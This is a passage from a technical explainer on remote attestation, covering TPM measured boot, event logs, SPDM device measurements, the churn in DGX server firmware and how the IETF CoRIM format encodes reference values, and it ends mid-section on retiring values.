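# Keeping Reference Measurements Current as Firmware Changes Across Large Fleets

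## What is a reference measurement, and who supplies it?

Remote attestation lets one computer check, over a network, what firmware and software another computer is running. Firmware is the low-level code that starts a machine and drives its components. As the machine being checked starts up, it takes a cryptographic hash of each piece of code. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that is always the same for the same file and changes if even one bit of the file changes. The machine then signs the record of these hashes with a protected key and sends it to whoever asked.

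To judge a firmware fingerprint, the examining party needs a list of the fingerprints of legitimate releases, supplied by someone in a position to know them. Each entry in the list is a reference measurement. The standards mostly call it a "reference value", and engineers often call it a "golden value".

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a bank system that refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state. It also describes a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the device holding the model has passed a check.

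### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Birkholz and colleagues use an example device with three stages: a BIOS in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel. The BIOS runs first. Before handing over control, it hashes the bootloader and protects the result so that the bootloader cannot alter it. The bootloader then hashes the kernel before starting it. This order matters because a tampered bootloader can misbehave once it runs, but its hash has already been recorded by then.

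No earlier stage exists to measure the first one. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025), from the industry body behind the security chips described next, notes that such a "root of trust" cannot produce meaningful evidence about itself. Someone else, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

On PCs and servers the record goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that typically has 24 slots called Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs. Software cannot simply write a value into a PCR. It can only "extend" the one already there, by a formula set out in TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project:

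PCR(new) = H( PCR(old) || H(data) )

H is the hash function, the two bars mean "joined end to end", and H(data) is the measurement of the component about to start.

Real hashes are 32 bytes or longer, so a toy version is easier to follow. In this one, each measurement is a two-digit number, "joined" means written side by side, and H is the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The first component's measurement is 42, and joining 00 and 42 gives 0042, which leaves a remainder of 42. The second component's measurement is 17, and joining 42 and 17 gives 4217, which leaves a remainder of 46, the final value.

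| Boot | First measurement | PCR after it | Second measurement | Final PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 42 | 42 | 17 | 46 |
| First component altered | 43 | 43 | 17 | 49 |
| Same components, order swapped | 17 | 17 | 42 | 93 |

Altering the first component changes the final value from 46 to 49, even though the second component is the same. The register holds one number that depends on all its inputs and their order.

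The toy hash is insecure. Someone who had booted the altered component could follow it with a chosen measurement of 14, and since 4314 also leaves a remainder of 46, the register would look clean again. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find that compensating input. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of a TPM textbook, use this one-way property to explain why software cannot remove a measurement.

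Platform firmware uses PCRs 0 to 7 and the operating system uses 8 to 15. In the firmware's group, even-numbered PCRs mostly cover code and odd-numbered ones configuration. PCR 0 covers the manufacturer's own firmware, PCR 2 covers third-party code such as that on an add-in card, and PCR 4 covers the operating-system loader. TianoCore's rules exclude anything that varies between boots, such as the clock, fan speed or boot count, and anything that identifies a single machine, such as a serial number. Without those exclusions, no two machines would produce the same value, and a reference value would work for one machine at most. Identical hardware can still produce different values in some registers. PCR 1, for example, includes the boot order, which an owner can change.

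When a verifier asks, the TPM signs the current register values. Arthur and Challener call the signed result an attestation, or a quote.

### The event log

A verifier that receives 49 instead of the expected 46 can tell that something differs, but not what. So the firmware also keeps an event log, an itemised list of everything it fed into the registers. Each entry gives the PCR's number, the hash algorithm and the resulting digest (Mutai, 2025, *Event Log Library*).

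The log is an ordinary file that an intruder can edit. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* quotes the usual answer, which is that nobody should trust the log by itself and that the PCR contents serve to validate it. The verifier "replays" the log by starting from the initial value, performing each extension itself and comparing the result with the signed PCR. In the toy example, if the machine booted the component with measurement 43 and the intruder changed that log entry to 42, replaying the log would give 46. The signed register holds 49, so the verifier would detect the forgery.

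Once the replay matches, the verifier can rely on the individual log entries and no longer needs to know the final register value in advance. Intel's documentation for its attestation service gives the example of a policy requiring that Secure Boot is on. The verifier replays the log for PCR 7, confirms that it matches, and then reads the entry that records the Secure Boot setting. An entry that holds the hash of a firmware image must still be compared with a reference value, so the log makes reference values finer-grained without removing the need for them.

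### Measurements from GPUs and network cards

A server contains many processors besides its main one, including those in GPUs and network cards, which run their own firmware. These devices can report through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a protocol from the industry association DMTF. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) reached version 1.4.0 in May 2025, and a collection of the SPDM specifications became an international standard as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). Products can lag well behind the specification. For example, the network devices that NVIDIA (2025) documents use SPDM 1.1.

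An SPDM device answers a GET_MEASUREMENTS request with a numbered list, rather than combining everything into a register. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* gives the list for one network card. Index 1 is the firmware version, four raw bytes that encode the major, minor and patch numbers. Index 2 is a 64-byte hash of the firmware, and index 3 is a hash of the firmware configuration the equipment maker set. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* gives the same first three entries for a chip that connects GPUs to each other.

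Each numbered value can be checked separately. If a firmware update leaves the configuration untouched, indexes 1 and 2 change but index 3 still matches its old reference value. A PCR extended with all three would change, but its value alone would not show which one had changed. Both schemes can be used in one machine. TianoCore's documentation describes host firmware that requests a device's SPDM measurements during boot and extends them into the TPM, with device firmware going into PCR 2 and device configuration into PCR 3. A verifier may then receive measurements of the same device's firmware both over SPDM and from the TPM.

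### Roles, and three kinds of statement

Most later work uses the vocabulary of RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation (Birkholz and colleagues, cited above). The Attester is the machine that reports on itself. The Verifier appraises the report, and the Relying Party acts on the Verifier's conclusion, for example by admitting the machine to a network. A Reference Value Provider supplies the Verifier with known-good values, and an Endorser vouches to it for things about the machine that the machine cannot credibly report. One company may hold several of these roles.

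The Verifier therefore works from statements with different authors. For a network card they might look like this:

- Evidence comes from the card. It is the signed message in which index 2 holds a particular hash, and it describes what this card is running.
- A reference value comes from whoever knows the firmware, here the vendor. It gives the hash that index 2 ought to hold for a given release, and it describes every card on that release.
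- An Endorsement comes from somebody who knows how the card was built. The Trusted Computing Group's example is a manufacturer's assertion that it permanently disabled a debug mode in the factory.

The certificate for the key that signs the Evidence is a borderline case. Birkholz and colleagues treat a manufacturer's certificate as a kind of Endorsement, while Howard, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values*, an IETF draft on how Verifiers fetch this material, classify the verification key separately, as a "trust anchor". For a fleet, the practical difference is that debug fuses and factory certificates mostly stay the same for years, whereas a reference value goes out of date with the next firmware release.

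The term "reference value" is also slightly broader than "golden value". A golden value normally implies a test for equality, but Birkholz and colleagues also allow other comparisons, such as membership of a set or of a range bounded by reference values.

### Who supplies the values

The manufacturer is usually the Reference Value Provider, since it built the firmware and can hash it before anyone installs it. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* describes the simple case, in which the manufacturer issues a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a file of expected values for its platform, and the Verifier compares the machine's PCRs and event log with it. CoRIM, the IETF's draft manifest format, serves the same purpose.

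One manufacturer seldom supplies all the reference values for a machine, however. Howard and colleagues list silicon manufacturers, device manufacturers, firmware houses, system integrators and service providers as possible sources for a single Attester. They expect some Verifiers to use an aggregator, which collects values from all of these and delivers them together. This saves the Verifier work, but it must then either trust the aggregator or audit what it collected. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that manufacturers might not be the most trusted source, and Verifiers typically have a policy that names the providers they trust.

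One company can both supply the reference measurements and check devices against them, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview*, the company runs a RIM Service that publishes signed golden measurements and a Remote Attestation Service that fetches them, compares them with a GPU's Evidence and returns a signed result. A customer can take over the Verifier role by running a local verifier, but the golden measurements still come from NVIDIA.

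A fleet operator can also act as its own provider, at least for the last step. According to Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024), Google's control plane keeps a model of each machine's hardware and a set of expectations about the software it should run, and generates a signed policy for the machine from the two. Unlike a vendor, the operator knows which of several legitimate releases the machine should be running today.

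### One check, from challenge to verdict

*Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), summarises the common protocol in four steps. The Verifier generates a random challenge, sends it, receives a proof computed over the device's state and the challenge, and validates the proof. Google's data centres run the same exchange at scale, just before the job scheduler places work on a machine.

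1. The verifier retrieves the signed policy for that machine, confirms the signature and confirms that Google has not revoked the policy. The reference values enter here.
2. It sends the machine a challenge containing a nonce, a random number used once. A machine may contain several measuring components, one for the main processor and another for a network card, say, and each must answer. A management controller on the machine carries the messages, but it needs no special trust because the answers are signed.
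3. Each component returns its measurements, signed together with the nonce. An intruder cannot substitute an answer recorded last week, since it would contain the wrong nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signatures, traces them to the hardware identities in the policy, and checks the nonce.
5. It compares the measurements with the policy's expectations.

If everything passes, the machine receives short-lived credentials and user data. If not, it gets no customer work and an alert goes to the repair system.

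In RATS terms, the machine is the Attester, and the scheduling side is both Verifier and Relying Party, which RFC 9334 permits. When those two roles are separate, the system can use either of two models. In the "passport" model, the Attester sends its Evidence to the Verifier and carries the signed result to the Relying Parties that need it. In the "background check" model, the Attester sends its Evidence to the Relying Party, which forwards it to the Verifier. In both models only the Verifier needs the reference values, so a stale list at one Verifier affects every party that depends on it.

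### A valid signature is not a matching measurement

Secure boot and attestation both involve signatures and hashes, and newcomers often confuse them. Secure boot happens entirely inside the machine, without an outside party. Before running an image, the firmware checks it against a database of accepted signers and hashes (and another of forbidden ones), and refuses to run it if it fails. The check establishes whose key signed the code.

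Secure boot does not establish which release is running. Suppose a vendor signs version 1, finds a serious flaw in it and signs version 2. Unless somebody adds version 1 to the forbidden list, both pass secure boot, so an intruder can reinstall the flawed version without breaking a signature. The two versions have different hashes, so a Verifier that holds reference values can tell them apart and reject the old one. The firmware also measures secure boot itself, recording its settings and the database entry that approved each image in PCR 7. If that entry is a signer's certificate, it can be the same for both versions.

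An operator may also build its own firmware, list its hash as a reference value and accept it in attestation, even though no vendor signed it.

Unlike a measurement check, a signature check accepts the vendor's next release without anyone updating a list. Banks and colleagues state that, for measurements, the Verifier has to know in advance the states that the device can be in. The Trusted Computing Group likewise allows for Evidence that needs updated Reference Values before appraisal will succeed. A machine that has installed a genuine, correctly signed update sends Evidence with a valid signature over a hash that is not yet on the Verifier's list. A machine with a firmware implant can send the same kind of Evidence, and an equality check against the list rejects both.

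## Why does one firmware update invalidate many stored values?

The number of stored values that a release makes obsolete depends on what the Verifier stores. If it stores final PCR values, it needs one for every combination of software that a machine may legitimately boot, and one update changes the value for every combination that contains the updated part.

### Combinations and components

Ryan Hurst, an engineer who has worked on firmware transparency at Google, describes an example fleet in *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* (Unmitigated Risk blog, April 2026). The fleet runs 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 configurations of the initrd, the temporary file system that Linux loads before its real one. These can occur in any combination, so one hardware model has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations of PCR values, and five models have 360. Hurst calls the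 number effectively unbounded once boot parameters vary too.

Suppose the vendor replaces one of the three firmware versions. The old version was part of 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 of the 72 combinations, so 24 stored entries go stale and the Verifier needs 24 new ones, even though only the firmware changed.

A list of component hashes grows by addition instead. The same model needs 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 entries, and the firmware update replaces one of them. Separate lists for five such models would hold 60 entries. If the models share their bootloaders, kernels and initrds, one common list needs only 15 firmware entries and 9 others.

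| What the Verifier stores | One model | Five models | Entries that one firmware update replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of final PCR values | 72 | 360 | 24 |
| Component hashes | 12 | 24 to 60 | 1 |

The shorter list only works if the machine also sends its event log. (A later section covers policies built on the log.)

Both counts are simplified. A Verifier that compares each register separately has to multiply only the counts for components that share a register. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list of which Linux software writes to which PCR, records that the common GRUB bootloader measures every file it reads into PCR 9. The kernel and initrd therefore share PCR 9, while the firmware goes into PCR 0 and the bootloader into PCR 4. The example then needs 3 + 2 + (4 × 3) = 17 values. The count of 12 is too low for real machines because one firmware release usually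 produces several log entries.

### What each register contains

NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* goes through the event log of a Dell machine register by register. It is part of the documentation for NICo, NVIDIA's software for provisioning data-centre machines. The machine had booted "scout", the small image that NICo runs when a machine joins the fleet and again after a tenant returns it. In the table, a "separator" is a fixed marker that the firmware records between boot phases. The last column draws on both NVIDIA and the UAPI Group.

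| PCR | Contents in the Dell log | What changes the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First firmware code and its version, further firmware blobs | Firmware update |
| 1 | Platform settings, device table, boot order and boot entries | Boot order, settings, replaced hardware |
| 2 | 29 drivers that run before the operating system | Driver update, new add-in card |
| 3 | Separator only | Nothing on this machine |
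| 4 | A Dell system utility and the scout image | New bootloader or boot image |
| 5 | Record of the handover to the operating system | Nothing routine here; elsewhere, disk partitioning |
| 6 | Separator only | Nothing on this machine |
| 7 | Secure Boot setting, its key databases, memory-access protection | Switching Secure Boot on or off, new keys |
| 8 | The name of the boot file | Choosing a differently named file |
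| 9 | Load options and initrd tags | New boot options or initrd |
| 10 | A one-letter marker | Unclear from the log |
| 11 | Kernel, initrd, command line and version details, each separately | New kernel, initrd or command line |

One update can change several registers. The scout image contains the kernel and the initrd, so a new kernel changes both PCR 4, which covers the whole file, and PCR 11, which covers the file's sections.

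A single firmware release can change several PCR values. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* describes a system BIOS that adds a new Microsoft key to the Secure Boot keys. The new BIOS code should change PCR 0, and the key should change PCR 7. According to NVIDIA's change history, an earlier BIOS for the same servers changed the default of a processor setting called SncEn, which would also change PCR 1 on firmware that measures such settings.

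NICo further increases the work a BIOS update requires because it groups golden values by vendor, product name and BIOS version. A machine with a new BIOS goes into a new group that has no golden values yet, so somebody has to approve a full set, including values for the registers that did not change, either directly or through a standing rule.

The Dell table is a poor guide to other machines. Hurst reports that Dell writes proprietary configuration data into PCR 6 in undocumented formats, but the Dell log that NVIDIA examined has only a separator there. The practice presumably varies between Dell models or versions. Under the Trusted Computing Group's recommendations, a change to the firmware or its configuration should alter what goes into PCR 0 or 1. But vendors rarely document what their firmware measures, so *TPMSpy* (2026), a paper on tracing how software uses the TPM, could predict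 only that at least one value would differ between two firmware versions.

### Identical software, different values

A PCR's value depends on the order of its inputs, so it can change even when the software has not. Hurst notes that two boots of the same machine can differ in the order in which drivers initialise and the order in which the firmware lists its hardware-description tables and probes peripherals.

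If the 29 drivers measured into the Dell machine's PCR 2 always load in the same order, they produce one final value. If three of them could load in any order relative to each other, the same software would have 3! = 6 valid final values, and five such drivers would give 120. A list of driver hashes would stay the same length in every case, because a driver has the same hash wherever it appears in the log.

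Operating systems are less predictable than firmware. According to the Trusted Computing Group's specification, as quoted by Hurst, operating-system boot code is "usually non-deterministic" and may never have a single known-good value. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting client applications, gives one specific cause, which is that Linux does not necessarily load kernel modules in a fixed order. In the paper's design, PCRs 10 and 11 can therefore differ between machines with the same software. The paper avoids this by assuming a kernel with every required module built in. That assumption fits GPU servers poorly, because the NVIDIA driver is normally a loadable module.

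Repairs and reconfiguration have the same effect. Replacing a memory module can change PCR 1, and repartitioning a disk can change PCR 5. ZEDEDA's *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide* warns that the cause of a PCR 1 change is hard to identify without event logs from both before and after it.

### How often the parts of an AI server change

The TPM covers only part of a server. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) treats the baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer that administrators use to control a server remotely, as a separate platform from the host that the TPM measures. GPUs, network cards and switch chips can report their measurements separately, over SPDM.

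NVIDIA publishes a table of component versions with each firmware release for the DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, so its public record is unusually clear. The first release, *Version 25.11.1*, came out in November 2025 (the first two numbers give the year and month), and six more followed by August 2026. Comparing consecutive tables gives the following counts.

| Part of the DGX B300 | Version changes in about nine months |
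|---|---|
| Host BMC | 4 |
| System BIOS (the UEFI firmware) | 2 |
| GPU firmware (VBIOS) | 3 |
| Management controller on the GPU tray | 3 |
| NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs | 4 |
| Root-of-trust chips on the GPU tray | 2 |
| ConnectX-8 network card (in the tables only since May) | 1 |
| TPM firmware | 2 |
| Four kinds of programmable logic chip | 7 |
| Solid-state drives | 1 |
| Total | 29 |

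The number of parts changed varies from one update to the next. In NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide*, Version 25.11.2 changed three parts, Version 25.12.1 changed only the NVSwitch, and Version 26.03.1 changed eleven. Later versions changed five (26.05.1), three (26.07.1) and six (26.08.1).

The multiplication Hurst describes also occurs in the March batch. A machine partway through that update could in principle hold any mixture of old and new versions of eleven parts, which gives 2^11 = 2,048 states, although the order of installation rules most of them out. A Verifier that stores component values needs new entries for the eleven parts, whatever the mixture.

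The 29 changes in nine months amount to about 39 a year. Some of them may never reach a Verifier, since drives and logic chips do not necessarily report measurements. The components in the first seven rows are the most likely to report them, and they account for 19 changes, or about 25 a year.

Firmware changes less on older servers. Between NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1* for the DGX H100 and the July 2026 release, also about nine months, the BMC changed three times, the system BIOS twice and the GPU tray's management controller once. The VBIOS and NVSwitch firmware did not change. For the still older DGX A100, NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1* also lists no change to either.

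The highlights in release notes don't reliably show what changed. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* for the H100 lists no BIOS fixes, but its table lists BIOS version 1.7.8, while October's table listed 1.6.7. Anyone maintaining reference values has to compare the tables.

Some fixes also give operators a strong reason to update quickly. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a VBIOS fault that made GPUs hang after more than 60 days of uptime, and the B300 received the same fix that month. When operators rush to install such a fix, new measurements appear on many machines at about the same time.

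### Parts that the server tables miss

Network cards have their own release schedule. NVIDIA published three updates to the ConnectX-8's long-term-support firmware between December 2025 (NVIDIA (2025)) and June 2026 (NVIDIA (2026)), and it releases newer branches in parallel. The DGX B300 tables list version 40.48, NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* describe 40.49, and Cisco tested its ConnectX-8 server guide with 40.47. A fleet with servers from two makers can therefore have two current, legitimate firmware versions for the same card.

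Switches add more firmware components. NVIDIA's manual for its NVLink switch trays lists six update steps, for the BMC, two kinds of logic chip, the root-of-trust chip, the BIOS and the operating system, though not every release includes all six. For InfiniBand, NVIDIA had reached the fifth update of a 2023 support branch by July 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). That update contains no bug fixes, but a Verifier that checks the version number still needs a new entry for it.

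CPU microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, is not listed in the DGX tables. Hurst counts microcode patches among the inputs to PCR 0, while the UAPI Group lists microcode add-ons loaded by the Linux boot stub under PCR 12. A microcode fix can therefore look like a firmware change on one machine and an operating-system change on another. It can also be hidden inside another update. According to Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware*, updating the management-controller firmware on one GPU tray automatically updates the processor and GPU firmware.

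GPU drivers are missing from the tables for a different reason. They are host software, but they still affect the GPU's measurements. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified NVIDIA kernel module and still passing attestation. The reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself. A driver release that carries new GPU firmware should therefore change the GPU's measurements, while changing only the kernel module does not.

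A fleet of B300 and H100 servers would thus have roughly 25 + 8 = 33 changes a year in parts that probably report measurements. This is a minimum, because it leaves out GPU drivers, kernels, separate switches and any network firmware that the operator installs outside NVIDIA's server packages. One change can also alter several values, such as a network card's version number and its firmware hash.

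An update can also change which measurements a device reports. According to NVIDIA's change history for the B300, the ConnectX-8 omitted index 51 from its full list of measurements, although a Verifier could still request it individually. GPU-tray package 1.5.00 fixed the omission.

### Measurements that vendors leave out

A vendor can publish a reference value only if it holds for every machine of that kind. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, which covers switch trays, says the manifests omit instance-specific measurements, such as serial numbers, and deprecated or unused indexes. It tells Verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. For TPMs, NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* limits the published PCR values to those that stay the same across hardware instances and system configurations.

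PCR 1 is the register most likely to fail that test. TianoCore has a rule against measuring serial numbers, but the UAPI Group notes that PCR 1 typically contains them. On Linux, PCR 15 can also hold the machine's own ID and a disk-encryption key, so its value should differ on every machine. Operators who want to check such registers need separate expected values for each host. An Intel guide puts these in a "host-unique" set, separate from the sets for the platform and the operating system.

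NVIDIA advises NICo operators to study past reports to find out which PCRs change, then monitor the stable ones that matter for their purpose. Stability alone is a poor criterion. One example in the documentation, for a permissive set-up, records only PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6. On the Dell machine, PCRs 3 and 6 contain only separators and PCR 5 only the routine handover, so this choice would cover nothing substantive except the firmware in PCR 0. It also omits PCR 7, where the Dell log showed that Secure Boot was off.

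## How does a CoRIM file describe legitimate firmware?

A CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is a signed file that lists the measurements a product should report when it runs a particular firmware release. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, defines the format, and the rules below come from its revision 12 of 1 November 2026. The files use CBOR, a compact binary encoding that can hold lists, maps, text and numbers, as JSON does, plus raw bytes.

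NVIDIA publishes a CoRIM file for firmware 28.39.4082 of its ConnectX-7 network card, and a page on the IETF working group's wiki shows its decoded contents. The file is 667 bytes long, including 256 bytes for the four hashes it gives as expected measurements. NVIDIA built it to an older revision of the specification, so some of its wrapping differs from the current rules, but the layers are the same.

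| Layer | What it does | In the ConnectX-7 file |
|---|---|---|
| Signed envelope | Identifies the signer and protects the contents | Signer "NVIDIA" |
| Manifest (CoRIM) | Names the file and holds one or more descriptions | "ConnectX-7_28.39.4082", with one description |
| Module description (CoMID) | Describes hardware or firmware | "15b3102115b3003300-28.39.4082" |
| Triple | Ties an environment to measurements | One reference-value triple |
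| Environment | Identifies the thing measured | Vendor "NVIDIA" |
| Measurements | Give the expected values | One raw value and four SHA-512 digests |

### The envelope and the manifest

The envelope follows COSE, the standard way of signing CBOR data. It has a protected header, an unprotected header, a payload and a signature. The signature covers the protected header and the payload, so nobody can change the signer's name or a hash without invalidating the signature. The protected header holds the signature algorithm, the content type and the signer's identity, and can also hold start and end dates for the signature. The payload is normally the manifest, but a signer can instead include only the manifest's hash and send the manifest separately.

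Revision 12 lets several parties sign the same manifest, whereas a June 2026 editors' copy by Birkholz and colleagues allowed only one signature. A fleet operator could add its own approval to a vendor's manifest without altering it. A provider can also send an unsigned manifest over a secure channel, and the Verifier then treats the authenticated sender as the signer.

Inside the envelope, the manifest needs only an identifier and at least one "tag", the draft's word for a self-contained description. A CoMID tag describes hardware or firmware, a CoSWID tag describes software, and a CoTL tag lists which other tags are active. The manifest may also include a validity period, the names of the responsible organisations, the addresses of related files, and a profile.

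A profile is a separate published document that adapts CoRIM to one type of device, for example by making an optional field compulsory or adding a new kind of measurement. Birkholz and colleagues require a Verifier to reject the whole manifest if it does not recognise the profile, and any change to a profile requires a new identifier. These rules stop a Verifier from misreading values it doesn't understand. However, when a vendor revises its profile, Verifiers that have not updated their software can end up rejecting its next manifests, even if the hashes inside are ordinary ones.

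NVIDIA's file names no profile. The IETF wiki page lists this as a fault because a file that does not use DICE, the Trusted Computing Group's scheme for device identity and measurement, should state which conventions it does use. Under the current draft, a profile must explain how the device's keys are represented and which part of the device they belong to. Without a profile, the Verifier's developer has to find this information elsewhere and build it into the software.

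The wiki page also criticises how NVIDIA supplies the signer's certificate. The certificate's address is in the manifest's list of related files, so a Verifier has to decode the manifest to find the certificate it needs to check the manifest. The draft makes that list advisory, so a compliant Verifier may ignore it. The wiki page recommends putting the whole certificate chain up to the issuer, not just the signer's certificate, in the standard COSE header field for certificates.

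### Environments and measurements

A CoMID consists mainly of triples. A triple is a statement that links a subject to an object, such as "this network card should have these measurements". The subject is an "environment", and the draft allows three ways to identify one:

- A class covers every device of a kind. Its fields are a class identifier, vendor, model, layer (the position in the boot sequence) and index (which of several identical parts it is).
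- An instance is a single device, which the author can identify by its public key, for example.
- A group is a set of devices that share an identifier, for instance to hide which member is reporting.

Firmware hashes normally belong to a class. An instance is better for values that differ from machine to machine, such as a PCR 1 value that includes a serial number.

The environment in the ConnectX-7 file is a class with one field, the vendor "NVIDIA". The IETF wiki page's main criticism is that it has no class identifier or model. The product appears only in the names of the manifest and the CoMID, so software cannot filter triples by product. A service that answers queries by product, as CoSERV does, would have to make up a class identifier. Revision 12 requires the class fields to combine into a name that is highly unlikely to collide with any other. "NVIDIA" alone fits every product the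 company makes, so the file would probably break this rule.

The triple's object is a list of measurements. Each can have a key that identifies the measured element, and for an SPDM device the key can simply be the index number from the device's own list. NVIDIA's file has five:

| Key | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw value, 4 bytes | 00 00 00 01 |
| 2 | SHA-512 digest | f8 f6 ea 6f … |
| 3 | SHA-512 digest | 05 98 af 8e … |
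| 4 | SHA-512 digest | 52 cf 17 2e … |
| 5 | SHA-512 digest | 6a c2 ed c7 … |

The file does not explain what the entries mean. According to the wiki page, the keys nearly match the SPDM measurements that NVIDIA documents for the card, but key 1 is undocumented. NVIDIA does document key 1 for the BlueField-3, and the wiki page's interpretation, by analogy, is that the value is a firmware configuration numbered 1.0.0. On the newer ConnectX-8, index 1 is the firmware version, but the value in this file is four bytes equal to 1, which can't encode the release number 28.39.4082. The release number therefore appears only in names in this file, and a Verifier recognises the release by its hashes.

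A measurement can also hold a version string, a security version number (SVN), a serial number, flags such as "debug mode is on", or a set of registers such as a TPM's PCRs. A raw value can have a mask that marks which bits to compare, which helps when a vendor packs fixed and variable settings into the same bytes.

The version typically changes with every update, while the SVN typically changes only when a security-relevant fix ships and can never decrease. An Endorser can give a minimum SVN instead of an exact one. If the minimum is 4, a device that reports 4 or 9 meets it, and one that reports 3 does not. Birkholz and colleagues treat anything below the minimum as unsafe for normal use. The ConnectX-7 file includes neither a version nor an SVN.

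### Reference values and endorsements

A reference-value triple gives measurements that the device is expected to report. An endorsed-value triple adds facts that the device does not report, such as a test result or a certification. It applies whenever the named environment is present.

Often a fact is true of only one firmware release. A laboratory may have certified version 2 but not version 3, for example. The draft handles this with conditional endorsements, which take effect only if the device's state meets specified conditions. A provider could write that if the firmware digest is f8f6ea6f…, the firmware has a particular certificate. The conditions can cover several environments at once.

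A conditional endorsement series is a list of conditions that the Verifier checks in order, stopping at the first match. In the draft's example, version 1.0 of a component has a known vulnerability and version 2.0 does not, so the Verifier adds the vulnerability's number to its record for version 1.0 and "none" for version 2.0. A vendor could use this to label an old release as flawed without withdrawing its reference value. The operator's policy could then distinguish a machine with genuine but outdated firmware from one with unknown firmware. Birkholz and colleagues require Verifiers to support reference values, endorsed values and plain conditional endorsements, but only recommend support for series. A vendor that wants every Verifier to be able to process the label should therefore write it as a set of plain conditional endorsements.

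Other triples cover device identity keys, the keys that sign Evidence, which parts make up a device, and which parts depend on others for their trustworthiness.

### How a Verifier matches Evidence

The draft describes a reference procedure and recommends that Verifiers follow it. The Verifier keeps a working record of everything that anyone has claimed about the device, together with who claimed it. The draft calls this record the Appraisal Claims Set. The Verifier fills it in four phases:

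1. It checks the signatures and dates on all its inputs, discards any that fail, and converts the rest into a common internal form. SPDM or TPM Evidence needs translating at this point, because neither arrives in CoRIM's structure.
2. It copies the device's Evidence into the record, marked as coming from the device.
3. It compares each reference-value triple with the record. Where the environment and the measurements match, it adds the matching claims again, this time with the authority of the Reference Value Provider. The draft calls such claims "corroborated".
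4. It tests the conditions of the endorsements and adds the Endorser's claims where they hold.

After that the Verifier applies its own policy, which decides what the record is worth. The draft leaves this step out.

A reference triple matches when every field in it exists in the Evidence and satisfies the expected value. The Verifier ignores any extra fields in the Evidence. Suppose a ConnectX-7 on firmware 28.39.4082 reports indexes 1 to 5 and several more. The first five match, so the Verifier adds NVIDIA's authority to those five claims only.

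The missing class identifier matters because environments match by containment. If the Verifier's translation step labels every NVIDIA part with its vendor, the environment "vendor NVIDIA" also matches the GPUs and switches in the same server. The digests should still prevent a wrong acceptance, since a GPU's firmware has different hashes. But because the Verifier can't select by product, it has to compare the triple with every NVIDIA part in the server.

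Suppose the card has installed a newer release. The Verifier adds the card's claims to the record in phase 2, but in phase 3 it finds no triple containing the digest for index 2, so it adds nothing. The claims remain in the record on the device's authority alone, as they would for tampered firmware, because these phases have no "failed" outcome. A policy that requires corroboration rejects the card until a manifest for the new release arrives.

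### Several acceptable values for one component

During an update, a fleet has at least two legitimate releases of the same component. Birkholz and colleagues require a separate reference-value triple for each acceptable state of an environment, and they expect a device to match only one of these triples at a time.

Separate triples prevent values from different firmware releases from being mixed. Suppose two releases of the ConnectX-7 firmware differed in all five measurements. If a provider could list two alternatives for each measurement, the file would allow 2^5 = 32 combinations, and 30 of them would mix values from the two releases in combinations that NVIDIA never shipped. Two separate triples allow exactly two states. For the same reason, the Verifier must not merge two entries that give conflicting values for the same measurement.

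The draft allows several digests in one measurement, but each must use a different hash algorithm on the same input. The list might hold the SHA-256 and SHA-512 digests of one firmware image, for example. A provider therefore cannot use it to list the SHA-512 digests of two releases.

Some entries cover many states at once. A minimum SVN accepts every higher number, and an integer range accepts every number between its ends. Register sets, which can represent PCRs, accept every combination of the digests listed. In the draft's example, register 0 has one digest and register 1 has two, which makes two acceptable states. The digests for one register must again use different algorithms, so two releases whose PCR 0 values are both SHA-256 digests still need two triples.

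Separate triples tie together the values within one environment, but not values in different environments. According to the draft, reference-value triples alone cannot, in general, describe the state of a complex device. If each of the eleven parts in the DGX B300's March 2026 update were its own environment with an old and a new triple, every mixture of old and new parts would pass. This may be convenient for an operator in the middle of a rollout. A vendor that has tested only certain combinations could mark those with a conditional endorsement, and a Verifier's policy could require the mark.

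### Adding, correcting and retiring values

Adding a release does not require touching the old file. Suppose NVIDIA ships a ConnectX-7 release numbered 28.39.9000 (an invented number). It would proceed as follows:

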